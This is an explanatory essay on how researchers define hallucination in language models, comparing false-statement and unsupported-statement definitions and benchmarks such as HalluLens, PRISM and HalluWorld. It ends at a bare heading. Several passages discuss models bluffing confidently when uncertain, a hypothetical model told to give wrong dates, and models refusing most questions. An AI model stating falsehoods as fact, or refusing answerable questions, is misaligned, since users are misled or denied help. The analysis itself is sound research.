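# Defining hallucination in language models: does it matter whether the model knows the correct answer?

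## What do people disagree about when they define hallucination?

A language model is a computer program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that produces text in reply to a question or instruction. Language models sometimes say things that are false, or that they have no grounds for, in the same fluent style as everything else they produce. Researchers, companies and newspapers call these statements hallucinations, but they disagree about what the word covers.

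Two definitions of hallucination are widely used. The first defines it as a false or misleading statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an explanation for general readers, gives a typical version: "plausible but false statements generated by language models". The second defines it as a statement that the model's training data do not justify. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) call this "a common alternate definition" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the research paper behind OpenAI's explanation.

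The two definitions often pick out the same statements, but they can conflict. A model may repeat a mistake from its training text, producing a statement that is false but supported by the training data. It may also state something true that its training data do not support. Kalai and colleagues prove mathematical results that hold under both definitions, but only because the proofs assume error-free training text, which cannot support a false statement. They acknowledge that real training text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths".

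People also disagree about whether the definition should depend on what the model knows. A model can answer a question wrongly because it lacks the fact, or it can answer wrongly even though it gets the same question right when the user words it differently. Whether both should be called hallucinations depends on what one wants to use the term for, and neither of the two common definitions mentions the difference.

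### How a model answers without looking anything up

A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model predicts missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The finished model has no copy of that text to consult. Unless a developer connects it to a search engine or a user supplies a document, whatever it states about the world comes from the weights.

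Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, showed how well a model can answer questions using only what is stored in its weights. In their example, the pretraining text includes a sentence about Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth in January 1882, with some words blanked out. They then trained the model to answer questions from the question alone, so it had to produce Roosevelt's birth date from its weights. They called this "closed-book question answering", after exams in which students may not bring notes. A closed-book question is a factual question that the model must answer without documents or search, and parametric knowledge is the information in its weights that it can use to answer.

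Larger models had more of this knowledge. Roberts and colleagues tested models on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. The smallest, with 220 million parameters, scored 29.1%, and the largest, with 11 billion, scored 50.1%. Further pretraining on sentences with names and dates blanked out raised the largest model's score to 60.5%. Roberts and colleagues warned that the training method does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact, and that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". This early use of the word for closed-book errors ties it to uncertainty, which is not part of either of the two common definitions.

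A model may be unable to state a fact that it processed in training. *NanoKnow* (2026) reports tests of nanochat, a family of small language models, on questions whose answers appear in the models' own pretraining data. Every model became much more accurate when given a passage from that data. Without the passage, the models could not answer many of the questions, even though they had been trained on the text. Exposure did help, since the models did better on questions that their training data could answer than on other questions.

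A model can answer with a date even when it has not retained the correct one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none of them in autumn, when his birthday falls. According to OpenAI, a model can learn spelling from many examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern.

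Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on errors. They divide all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements and half are random errors. The model serves as the judge: an item counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If this judge misclassifies a share err_iiv of the items, then the share of errors in the text that the model generates obeys

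err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the real frequencies, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. With birthdays the middle term is small too, because each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The judge does poorly on dates it cannot infer, so the generated text must contain errors. A related result gives the rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has just been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

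A model can avoid such errors by abstaining, that is, declining to answer or replying "I don't know". OpenAI therefore sorts responses to a factual question into correct answers, errors and abstentions. Some models abstain far more often than others. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time and the older o4-mini 1%.

### How the word changed its meaning

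The survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces "hallucination" to the Latin *hallucinari*, to wander in the mind. Psychiatrists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries narrowed it to false perceptions without an external stimulus. Computer scientists first used the word in a positive sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that in work on images, "hallucinating" meant filling in plausible detail, for instance to sharpen a blurred picture.

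The use of "hallucination" to mean an error in generated text came from machine translation. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used the word for translations "completely untethered from the source material". People could identify these by comparing the translation with the source sentence, without checking outside facts.

Research on summaries kept the source text as the standard and exposed a difficulty with it, which is that true statements can count as hallucinations. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) called a summary hallucinated if any part of it lacked support in the document, whether or not it was true. One article in the study covered the choice of a Conservative candidate for mayor of London without giving the year of the election. A model's summary and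 the BBC journalist's own summary both added "2016". The year is correct, but the definition counts it as a hallucination in both summaries.

Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators check five summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machines and one by a journalist. They report hallucinations in more than 70% of single-sentence summaries. Most of these hallucinations added information from outside the document, and over 90% of the additions were wrong. So for the systems of 2020, defining hallucination as "unsupported by the document" or as "false" usually gave the same result. But the models with general pretraining also had the highest share of true additions, so the two definitions will probably disagree more often as models learn more about the world. Maynez and colleagues considered true additions acceptable if they improved the summary, but noted that the field had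 no consensus on this.

By the time of Ji and colleagues' survey, the standard definition of hallucination was text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". They separated faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the facts. If a model recites a real person's email address from its training data, and the address is not in the user's source, Ji and colleagues count this as hallucination. The training-data definition would not, because the address comes from the training data.

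People then began asking chatbots many questions without supplying a source text, and "hallucination" increasingly came to mean a false statement about the world. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace this shift in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* and give an example of the resulting confusion. A model reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is a fictional character and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general questions might not, because the reply is true.

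The two researchers differ over the reference, that is, whether to check an answer against a source document, the training data or facts about the world. A reference can itself be faulty. Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that an automatic comparison with an answer key had marked wrong, and found that only 62% were actually wrong. For example, the key listed only "Florida" as the place from which the United States launches space shuttles, so the comparison marked a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center as wrong.

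### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Many papers divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. The pair of terms has stayed the same while its meaning has shifted.

| Work | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Can an extrinsic one be true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Misuses information from the document | Adds information from outside the document | Yes |
| Ji and colleagues | Contradicts the source | The source neither supports nor contradicts it | Yes |
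| Kalai and colleagues | Contradicts the user's prompt | Contradicts the training data or external reality | Only if the training data are wrong |

Ji and colleagues illustrate their version with an article reporting that the American regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary that gives the year as 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one, because the article does not mention China. The addition might be true, but readers cannot tell from the article alone.

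Maynez and colleagues sorted hallucinations by where the material came from. One machine summary of the London article called Zac Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate". They classed this as intrinsic because the words came from the article, although they thought the article did not confirm the claim. By Ji and colleagues' wording, a claim that the source neither confirms nor contradicts would be extrinsic.

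Kalai and colleagues applied the terms intrinsic and extrinsic to conversation with a chatbot, where the prompt takes the place of the document. Their example of an intrinsic hallucination comes from asking DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which it answered with 2 or 3 in ten trials. They define extrinsic hallucinations as contradicting something, so a true addition like "2016" no longer counts. Two papers that report extrinsic hallucinations may therefore be counting different things. The older definitions are of little help with closed-book questions anyway, since the user provides no source. In 2022, Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for question answering, and noted that researchers in that area mostly treated world knowledge as the source.

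### The search for a better word

Surveys have not settled the definition of hallucination. *Do My Eyes Deceive Me?*, by Schmidtova, Calò and colleagues, reviewed 64 studies from 2019 to 2024 in which people judged hallucinations, and found substantial variation in both definitions and terminology. The definition can even change within a single text. OpenAI's explanation first describes cases in which a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true", then drops the word "confidently" a few lines later. That word affects whether a false answer counts as a hallucination when the model warns the user that it may be wrong. Several researchers call an answer confident if it expresses no doubt, whatever the model's internal uncertainty.

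Some people also object to the word itself, because a model perceives nothing. Even Kalai and colleagues, who keep the term, note that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), which found similar disorder in its own audit of hallucination papers, cites an earlier survey of researchers in which 40.46% preferred "fabrication". It doesn't give the details of the survey question, so the figure is better evidence that researchers are unhappy with "hallucination" than that they agree on a replacement. In its plain sense, fabrication means stating a specific claim that the speaker made up and has no source for, whether or not the claim turns out to be true, so it is a different concept from a false statement.

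Other researchers prefer "confabulation", a medical term for the false stories that some patients tell to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. Kim and colleagues think this term fits only errors from ignorance, where the model does not answer the question correctly under any tested condition. They use "semantic illusion" for errors despite knowledge, where the same model answers the question correctly under other tested conditions, such as a different wording. They call both kinds of error "hallucination", but only if the answer is confident.

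### Six answers to one question

Definitions are easier to compare on fixed cases. Suppose a minor chemist named Agnes Tolvery was born in 1868. In each of the six cases below, a user asks a language model for her birth year, and the model answers without documents or search. Tolvery and the six answers are invented.

1. The model has no information about Tolvery. It makes up a year and answers "1874".
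2. The model answers "1868" when the user words the question in other ways. To this wording it answers "1874".
3. The model has no information about Tolvery. It makes up a year and answers "1868", which happens to be right.
4. The model's training data include a reference work that wrongly gives 1874. The model repeats it and answers "1874".
5. The model answers "Perhaps 1874, but I am guessing".
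6. The model has the right year. An instruction at the start of the conversation tells it to give wrong dates, and it answers "1874".

Answers 1, 2, 4 and 6 are the same four digits. A reader who has only the text cannot tell them apart, and anyone who wants to treat them differently needs further evidence. For answer 2 it is enough to ask again in other words. For answer 4 someone has to search the training data, and for answer 6 someone has to see the instruction. (Whether answer 6 is a lie is a question of its own.)

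Answer 3 was made up in the same way as answer 1, but it happens to be correct, so it would pass any check against the facts. Answer 5 gives the same wrong year as four of the others but adds a warning.

The descriptions also take as given things that nobody can observe in a real model. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model knows a fact. If the fact never appears in the model's output, it may have been absent from training, or the model may have learned it but failed to retrieve it.

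Researchers have proposed four standards for deciding whether an answer is a hallucination. Some judge the output alone, comparing the answer as worded with a reference such as the facts about the world. Others check whether the training data supports the answer. A third group tries to establish whether the model had the right answer available when it gave the wrong one. A fourth looks for signs, in the model's wording or internal workings, of how sure it was.

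## Can hallucination be defined by the output alone?

The simplest way to decide whether an answer is a hallucination is to compare it with a reference and ignore how the model arrived at it. Two definitions do this. Under the false-statement definition, a hallucination is a confident answer that is false. Under the unsupported-statement definition, it is a confident answer that the reference does not support, even if the answer is true.

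The false-statement definition is easy to turn into a test. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a service for testing language models, uses a typical scoring rule that counts an incorrect answer as a hallucination, but not a correct answer or a reply that the model lacks the information. The US standards agency NIST uses much the same definition but calls the phenomenon confabulation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), summarizes the term as covering any false content that a system confidently presents. Kim and colleagues also start from confident incorrect answers, but they found that only 35% of recent papers on hallucination define it that way.

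*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, defines hallucination by lack of support, as information that is "not fully grounded or verifiable". In its formula, a checking procedure estimates the probability that a response agrees with the input or with outside knowledge, and the response is a hallucination if that probability is below a threshold ε. A statement can therefore count as a hallucination without being false, if nothing available confirms it.

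*Mycelium*, a study of hallucination tests (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), makes a finer distinction between claims that a given body of evidence supports, contradicts or leaves undetermined. A claim may also be correct even though the chosen document does not support it, or wrong even though the document does.

### True statements that count as hallucinations

The two definitions conflicted in research on summaries. Maynez and colleagues accepted correct additions that improve a summary, but researchers in the field did not agree about them. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) argued that such additions often help the reader. In their example, a news article about asylum quotas refers to a "Mr Juncker", and a machine-written summary identifies him as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker.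 The article contains neither the title nor the first name, but both are correct, and a reader who does not follow European politics needs them.

To find out how common such cases are, Cao and colleagues checked all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries by a model called BART. The articles supported 1,921 of them. Another 441 were absent from the article but true, 421 were absent and labelled non-factual, and 55 misrepresented something in the article. So slightly more than half of the additions were true, whereas Maynez and colleagues had found over 90% of additions wrong. The two studies counted different things, so the gap is not a reliable measure of progress. Cao and colleagues may also have undercounted true additions, because their annotators labelled an item non-factual whenever they found nothing online to prove or disprove it.

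The definition affects how developers train a model. Penalising every unsupported statement teaches the model to leave out Juncker's title. Cao and colleagues instead penalised only the items that an automatic classifier judged non-factual. They report that the summaries became more accurate without sticking more closely to the articles' wording.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, chose a compromise. They still call true additions hallucinations, but label them "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome them. Their test consists of summaries of 66 passages by ten models. Counting only unwanted hallucinations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49.18% of its summaries and ranked fourth. When they also counted benign and disputed cases, its rate was 83.61% and it tied for seventh place. (Bao and colleagues deliberately picked passages on which automatic detectors disagreed, so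 the rates do not apply to ordinary summaries.)

Both sides know what "unsupported" means for summaries, because there is a document to check. A closed-book question has no such document, so it is hard to say whether a lucky truth, a made-up answer that happens to be correct, is unsupported. In answer 3 of the six sample answers, the model knows nothing about the chemist Agnes Tolvery and makes up the right birth year, 1868. Answer 3 is supported if any record confirming the year is enough. If the model must have drawn on the support, answer 3 is unsupported, but nobody can tell that from the output.

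Li and colleagues call an answer a "procedural hallucination" when everything in it is true but nothing in the training data supports it, because its correctness is then "merely coincidental". This fits poorly with their basic definition, under which a hallucination is any response outside the set of acceptable responses to the question. A lucky truth is an acceptable response to the question about Tolvery, so they have to add it as a special case. The unsupported-statement definition can therefore cover the lucky truth in closed-book answers, but only by using information from outside the output, such as the training data.

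### The formula of Liu and colleagues

Earlier formal definitions compare a whole answer with a correct one. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) assumes a function *f* that gives the only correct output for every input, and defines hallucination as failing to reproduce that output. Read literally, this definition makes "I don't know" a hallucination unless *f* gives that reply. Li and colleagues allow several acceptable responses per question, but admit that their formula would still reject a correct answer in unexpected words.

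Liu and colleagues compare single claims instead of whole answers. They first published their definition in December 2025 and revised it in June 2026. It has four components:

- The reference world *W* is whatever counts as true for the task. Formally it consists of a set of possible states of the world, a set of possible interaction histories (instructions, earlier messages, logs) and rules for which combinations are admissible. In practice it may be a document, a database or a chess program.
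- The view function *V* picks out the part of that world that the model can see when it receives the input *x*.
- The conflict policy *P* settles which source prevails when sources disagree.
- The truth function *T* assigns each claim one of three values, "true", "false" or "unknown", given the reference world, the input and the conflict policy.

A person or program then splits the model's output *y* into the separate factual claims that a user can observe in it. If *C*(*y*) is the set of these claims, the definition reads:

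*y* is a hallucination if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *C*(*y*).

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers that Haruki Murakami won it for novels about alienation and surrealism. The reference world contains the facts in Nobel announcements and news archives, with the rule that the official records determine each year's winner. The model is given none of this and relies on its parametric knowledge, so the view is empty. The conflict policy is that real-world facts override the model's memory. Murakami does write novels about alienation and surrealism, but Jon Fosse won the 2023 prize. One false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination.

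The verdict is the same whether or not the model could have known the winner. A model whose training ended before the announcement would hallucinate just as much as one that had read about Fosse many times.

The conflict policy, by contrast, can change whether a reply counts as a hallucination. In Liu and colleagues' Sherlock Holmes case, the reply that Holmes has no real address is a hallucination if the passage giving his address overrides outside knowledge, but not if outside knowledge overrides the passage. Liu and colleagues do not try to decide which policy is right, but they want anyone who reports hallucinations to state the policy used.

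Splitting an answer into claims also involves choices, which Liu and colleagues leave to the designer of each test. One false claim is enough for an answer to count as a hallucination, so a long biography with a single wrong date gets the same verdict as one that is wrong throughout. Many tests therefore report the share of claims that are wrong, but Belikova and Rykov point out that this share depends on how finely the test divides the text.

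### Claims that nobody can check

The third truth value, "unknown", creates a gap in the definition. Liu and colleagues describe a model that reads a document about Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and then states that Freedonia's capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live there. The first claim is false, because the document says the country has no real capital city. The second is unknown. If the model had stated only the population, its answer would not have been a hallucination under the formula, even though it made the number up.

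The same can happen with real people. Liu and colleagues concede that no complete reference world exists for general questions, so testers have to use a limited one, such as a copy of Wikipedia from a certain date. That copy may well omit a minor chemist like Tolvery. The truth function then returns "unknown" for every year, and none of the six sample answers counts as a hallucination, not even the invented 1874 of answer 1. This gap is serious because references tend to lack obscure facts, and the result of Kalai and colleagues on facts that appear only once in training suggests that models often get such facts wrong.

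Others treat uncheckable claims more strictly. Li and colleagues count invented quotes and figures as hallucinations even if no record could refute them, and Cao and colleagues' annotators did something similar with names they could not trace. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, don't want to call a claim a hallucination just because the reference doesn't cover it. That is reasonable for a claim that may have a good source elsewhere, but it also exempts invented claims.

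*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), a later test by much of the same team, partly closes the gap. It puts models in simulated environments where a program tracks everything that is true. Some questions can't be answered from what the model has seen, and the correct reply is that it cannot tell. In the part of the test that uses records of computer commands, 107 of the 529 questions check whether models give a definite answer on insufficient evidence, which counts as an error. This fits the formula if we read a definite answer as also claiming, falsely, that the evidence settles the matter. An invented birth year might then count as a hallucination too. The paper that sets out the definition has no such rule, and says only that unknown claims may need separate rules.

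### Does the formula depend on what the model believes?

In prose, Liu and colleagues define hallucination as inaccurate internal world modelling that the user can observe. The word "internal" suggests that a hallucinating model must have a wrong picture of the world, but their formula refers only to the claims in the output. In answer 2, the model has presumably stored Tolvery's correct birth year, since it gives that year when the question is worded differently. Its answer of "1874" is still a hallucination under the formula, because the claim is false.

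Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. A model may have a wrong picture of the world, it may have a correct picture but choose a bad plan, or it may be uncertain, and possibly "know" this, while its training or instructions push it to sound sure. They write that their definition deliberately covers only the first. Planning errors are easy to distinguish from the first kind. Suppose a web page has one button to confirm a payment and one to cancel it. A program that tries to click a "Submit" button falsely implies that such a button exists, while a program that sees the page correctly but presses the wrong button implies nothing false.

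Bluffing is harder to exclude. If a model says that Murakami won the prize, and does so because its training rewarded confident answers, the claim is still false, and the formula has no term for why the model made it. Liu and colleagues accept this elsewhere in the paper, where they write that a model could have an excellent internal model of the world and still hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it has information about only part of the situation.

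Their best reply is probably their remark that hallucination concerns "the implied world those outputs assume". On this reading, that world is the one the answer describes, whatever the model has stored. The prose then fits the formula, but the definition no longer excludes bluffing, since a bluff also describes a false world.

Liu and colleagues also discuss the rival view that hallucination is mainly a problem of models failing to express uncertainty. They object that greater caution doesn't supply missing information. A program that has overlooked a button may avoid a false statement by saying it is unsure how to proceed, but it still can't finish the task. This is true of models that lack information, but it doesn't help us classify a model that has the right information and misstates it. *HalluWorld* drops the reference to internal models and defines a hallucination as an observable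 claim that is false in the reference world. The formula is best read in the same way, as a precise version of the false-statement definition.

### Arguments for looking only at the output

One argument is that the user suffers the same harm whatever the cause. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the risks that NIST is concerned with arise when users believe false content. Someone who copies "1874" into a biography of Tolvery has made the same mistake whether the model lacked the year or had it and misstated it. The harm is the same once the user believes the answer, but the chance of catching the mistake beforehand can differ. Rephrasing the question may produce the correct year in answer 2, where the model had it, but could do so only by luck in answer 1.

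Another argument for defining hallucination by the output alone is that many of the most widely used models are closed, so outsiders can send them questions but cannot inspect their weights or training data. *OpenHalDet* (2026), which compares methods for detecting hallucinations, recommends text-only methods for such models because they need no access to a model's internal signals. This argument is weaker than it may seem, because outsiders can still test whether a closed model gives the right answer under other conditions. One family of text-only methods collects several responses to the same question and measures how far they disagree, and anyone who can do this can also reword the question. Closed access is a much bigger obstacle to definitions that refer to the training data.

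The most convincing argument for defining hallucination by the output alone is that it makes models easier to compare. If a test ignores what each model knows, all models can answer the same questions and be marked with the same key. If the definition covered only errors a model makes despite knowing the correct answer, for example, testers would first have to find out what each model knows, and would then score each model on a different set of questions. Belikova and Rykov go further and treat hallucination as a property of the whole test set-up, including the question, the answer, the evidence and the unit of scoring, rather than of the model. They exclude the causes of hallucination from their study.

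A ranking from the University of Hong Kong illustrates the comparison argument. *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. Its definition of factual hallucination covers both "incorrect recall of known knowledge" and the fabrication of unknown information, such as invented events, according to HKU Business School's announcement, *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*. The ranking scores this separately from "faithful hallucination", which includes contradicting the context, ignoring instructions and making formatting errors. GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode came first overall, with 72 points out of 100 for avoiding factual hallucination and 100 for avoiding faithful hallucination. Claude 4 Opus in its thinking mode scored slightly higher for avoiding factual hallucination, with 73.

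### Arguments against a single label

The Hong Kong ranking also shows that such a score doesn't indicate whether a model had learned the facts it got wrong. DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-T1 both got 49 points for factual hallucination and 80 for faithful hallucination. One might mostly misstate things it has learned while the other mostly makes up things it has not, and their scores would still be the same. The difference may not matter to a user choosing between them, but it matters to a developer who wants to improve one of them if the two kinds of error have different remedies.

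In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make this objection to existing tests in general. They argue that scoring outputs measures how severe hallucination is but gives little insight into where and why it arises. They built a test of 9,448 items in four groups, two of which concern knowledge. "Knowledge error" items are meant to catch wrong or outdated information in the model's weights. "Knowledge missing" items ask about things the model should have no information on, such as recent news, private data and invented entities.

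If performance on both groups depended on a single ability, models that do well on one group should do well on the other. Wu and colleagues ranked 24 models on each group and found a correlation of only 0.46 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had a lower error rate than Llama 3.3 70B on the knowledge-error items (16.31% against 19.75%) but about twice the rate on the knowledge-missing items (12.80% against 6.24%). An error rate averaged over both groups would not show this reversal.

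This evidence is limited, however, because Wu and colleagues sorted the questions in advance by what they expected models to know, and did not check whether each model could give the right answer under other conditions. The errors they call knowledge errors are also closer to answer 4, where the model has learned a wrong year, than to answer 2, where it has learned the right one.

*HalluWorld* defines hallucination by the output but has a similar result. In a simulated world of rooms and objects, Kimi K2.6 gave false answers to 9.3% of all questions and GPT-4o-mini to 28.1%. But on questions about cause and effect, such as what will happen after an action, Kimi gave false answers more often than GPT-4o-mini (47.4% against 30.9%). Liu and colleagues conclude that an overall rate mixes different failures and that testers should report the categories separately.

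So the objection is stronger against a single score than against an output-only definition. Testers can sort questions by topic or by the skill they require and still judge only the answers. But they cannot separate answer 1 from answer 2 without asking the same model at least one more question, because the question and the output are identical in both. Kim and colleagues use the false-statement definition to decide what is a hallucination, then test the model further to classify the cause.

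### Verdicts on the six answers

The table assumes that the reference includes Tolvery's true birth year, 1868.

| Answer | Confident and false? | Confident and unsupported? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No information, makes up "1874" | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Gives 1868 to other wordings, now "1874" | Yes | Yes |
| 3. No information, makes up "1868" | No | Yes, if the model itself must have had support |
| 4. Repeats "1874" from a faulty reference work | Yes | Depends on whether that work counts as support |
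| 5. "Perhaps 1874, but I am guessing" | No | No |
| 6. Told to give wrong dates, answers "1874" | Yes | Yes |

The false-statement definition classifies all six cases clearly, but it treats answers 1, 2, 4 and 6 alike. It also does not count answer 3 as a hallucination, even though the model made it up.

Answer 5 is not a hallucination under either definition because it expresses doubt. The formula of Liu and colleagues gives the same result because they exclude vague statements of likelihood, though not precise ones such as "70% likely". A model that began every answer with "perhaps" would therefore never count as hallucinating, however much it made up, so a test needs another way to penalise useless caution.

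Answer 6 is a problem for definitions that also count disobeying instructions as hallucination. Under the categories of Jiang and colleagues, "1874" is a factual hallucination. But if the user gave the instruction, the correct year would be a faithful hallucination, because it would break that instruction. The model could avoid both only by not giving a year, and even that would arguably ignore the instruction.

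Whether answer 4 is accurate depends on the reference it is checked against. "1874" is the wrong year for Tolvery's birth, but it matches the book that the model learned it from.

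## Should an answer be judged against the training data?

If answers are judged against the training data, answer 4 is not a hallucination, because the model took "1874" from a book in that data. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) defend this standard in *HalluLens* and build a set of tests around it. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data or the user's input. They use a separate term, factuality, for correctness about the world.

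They redefine the terms once more, calling a hallucination intrinsic if it is inconsistent with the input and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. For closed-book questions like the one about Tolvery, the extrinsic kind matters most.

### Outdated answers

Bang and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, the model answers that they took place in Tokyo in 2021. This was wrong by the time Bang and colleagues were writing, because Paris had hosted the Games in 2024. They call the answer a failure of factuality but not a hallucination, since it agrees with the model's training data.

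In one example from Bang and colleagues, a user asks about a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse, and the model praises its unusual collection of novels. The store doesn't exist, so no training text supports the description, and they count it as an extrinsic hallucination. In another example, the user supplies a document that says the 2024 Olympics were held on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. The model answers "Paris", which is true but contradicts the document, so Bang and colleagues count it as an intrinsic hallucination.

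They separate hallucination from factuality mainly because the remedies differ. A model that declines to answer when it is uncertain will invent fewer bookstores, but it needs newer data or a search engine to say correctly who hosted the 2024 Olympics. This is a good reason to record outdated and invented answers separately, but a weaker reason to call only the invented ones hallucinations, because a user who believes the outdated Tokyo answer is just as misinformed.

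The exemption also covers only answers that the training data support, and a model whose data end in 2023 has no support for naming a medal winner from 2024. Whether an outdated answer is false also depends on its wording. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists outdated information as a cause of factual errors and gives an example. Asked when Russia attacked Kyiv, ChatGPT replied that, as of its last update in September 2021, Russia had not done so. That reply is out of date but true as worded, whereas the Tokyo answer is false because it gives no date for its information.

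Bang and colleagues credit two earlier works with distinguishing hallucination from factuality. Wang and colleagues do distinguish them, but they use hallucination for baseless content and for content that departs from the prompt. If a user asks for a fairy tale about a rabbit and a wolf, a tale about a rabbit and a dog is a hallucination in their sense. The other work is *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* by Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), which appeared in a journal in 2024. The 2023 version treats disagreement with world knowledge as one of two types of hallucination, so it supports the distinction less than Bang and colleagues suggest. Augenstein's later talk, *Detecting Factual Errors of Large Language Models* (2024), includes a table with a separate row for outdated knowledge, but that row lists hallucinations among the problems.

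### Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data

Bang and colleagues wrote three new tests of extrinsic hallucination. Applying their definition literally would have required searching the training data of every model they tested, so they used Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

PreciseWikiQA tests models on short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes 5,000 new questions from Wikipedia pages for each run, so that developers cannot train their models on a fixed list. The pages fall into ten levels of difficulty based on how central each page is in a network of links, which is a rough guide to how often training text covers the topic. Another model judges the replies. The test measures how often a model refuses to answer, what share of all questions it gets right, and how often it is wrong when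 it does answer, which Bang and colleagues call the hallucination rate.

LongWiki has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on Réunion. A model splits each reply into claims and compares them with passages from Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues left out the wider internet because it contains newer facts that the tested models could not have learned. The test measures the share of claims that Wikipedia supports. It also counts supported claims towards a quota of 32, so that a model cannot score well by writing one safe sentence.

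NonExistentRefusal tests how models respond to questions about things that don't exist. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They added 1,950 businesses, events and products that language models had invented and a web search could not find. The score is the share of replies that treat the thing as real. This test needs no stand-in for the training data, because the training data should contain no text about things invented for the test.

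The table gives results for five of the 13 models, all from 2024, in percent.

| Model | Refused (PreciseWikiQA) | Wrong when it answered (PreciseWikiQA) | Correct, of all questions (PreciseWikiQA) | Claims supported (LongWiki) | Treated as real (NonExistentRefusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.13 | 45.15 | 52.59 | 71.03 | 42.31 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.77 | 26.84 | 31.62 | 56.94 | 6.88 |
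| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.09 | 48.37 | 8.73 | 45.36 | 13.18 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.68 | 56.24 | 18.96 | 56.97 | 36.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.77 | 81.19 | 17.34 | 39.45 | 86.36 |

GPT-4o answered the most short questions correctly, and its claims in long replies were the best supported. Llama 3.1 405B was wrong less often when it answered a short question, and it seldom accepted invented things as real, but it refused to answer more than half of the short questions. Which of the two hallucinates less depends on the test and on how one counts refusals.

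A low score on NonExistentRefusal doesn't prove that a model can tell real things from invented ones. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented things, but it also refused 83% of the questions about real ones, so it may just refuse a lot. A tendency to refuse doesn't fully explain the scores, though, because Claude 3 Sonnet refused about as many short questions as Llama 3.1 405B and accepted more than five times as many invented things. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) adopt the HalluLens definition and tests in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* They add that NonExistentRefusal measures a failure to abstain and does not directly identify made-up statements.

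PreciseWikiQA counts an answer as a hallucination if it disagrees with the answer key from Wikipedia, without checking whether other training text supports it. A model that repeats an error from another website therefore gets the same mark as one that invents an answer, although only the invention is a hallucination by the definition. In effect, PreciseWikiQA applies the false-statement definition to questions whose answers the model has probably seen. Bang and colleagues come close to acknowledging this when they discuss SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions on which OpenAI reports abstentions. They classify it as a test of factuality but say it could serve as an approximate test of hallucination if its scores were interpreted differently, since about 80% of its questions come from Wikipedia. SimpleQA also ranks models in a similar order to PreciseWikiQA.

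### Tracing errors to the training text

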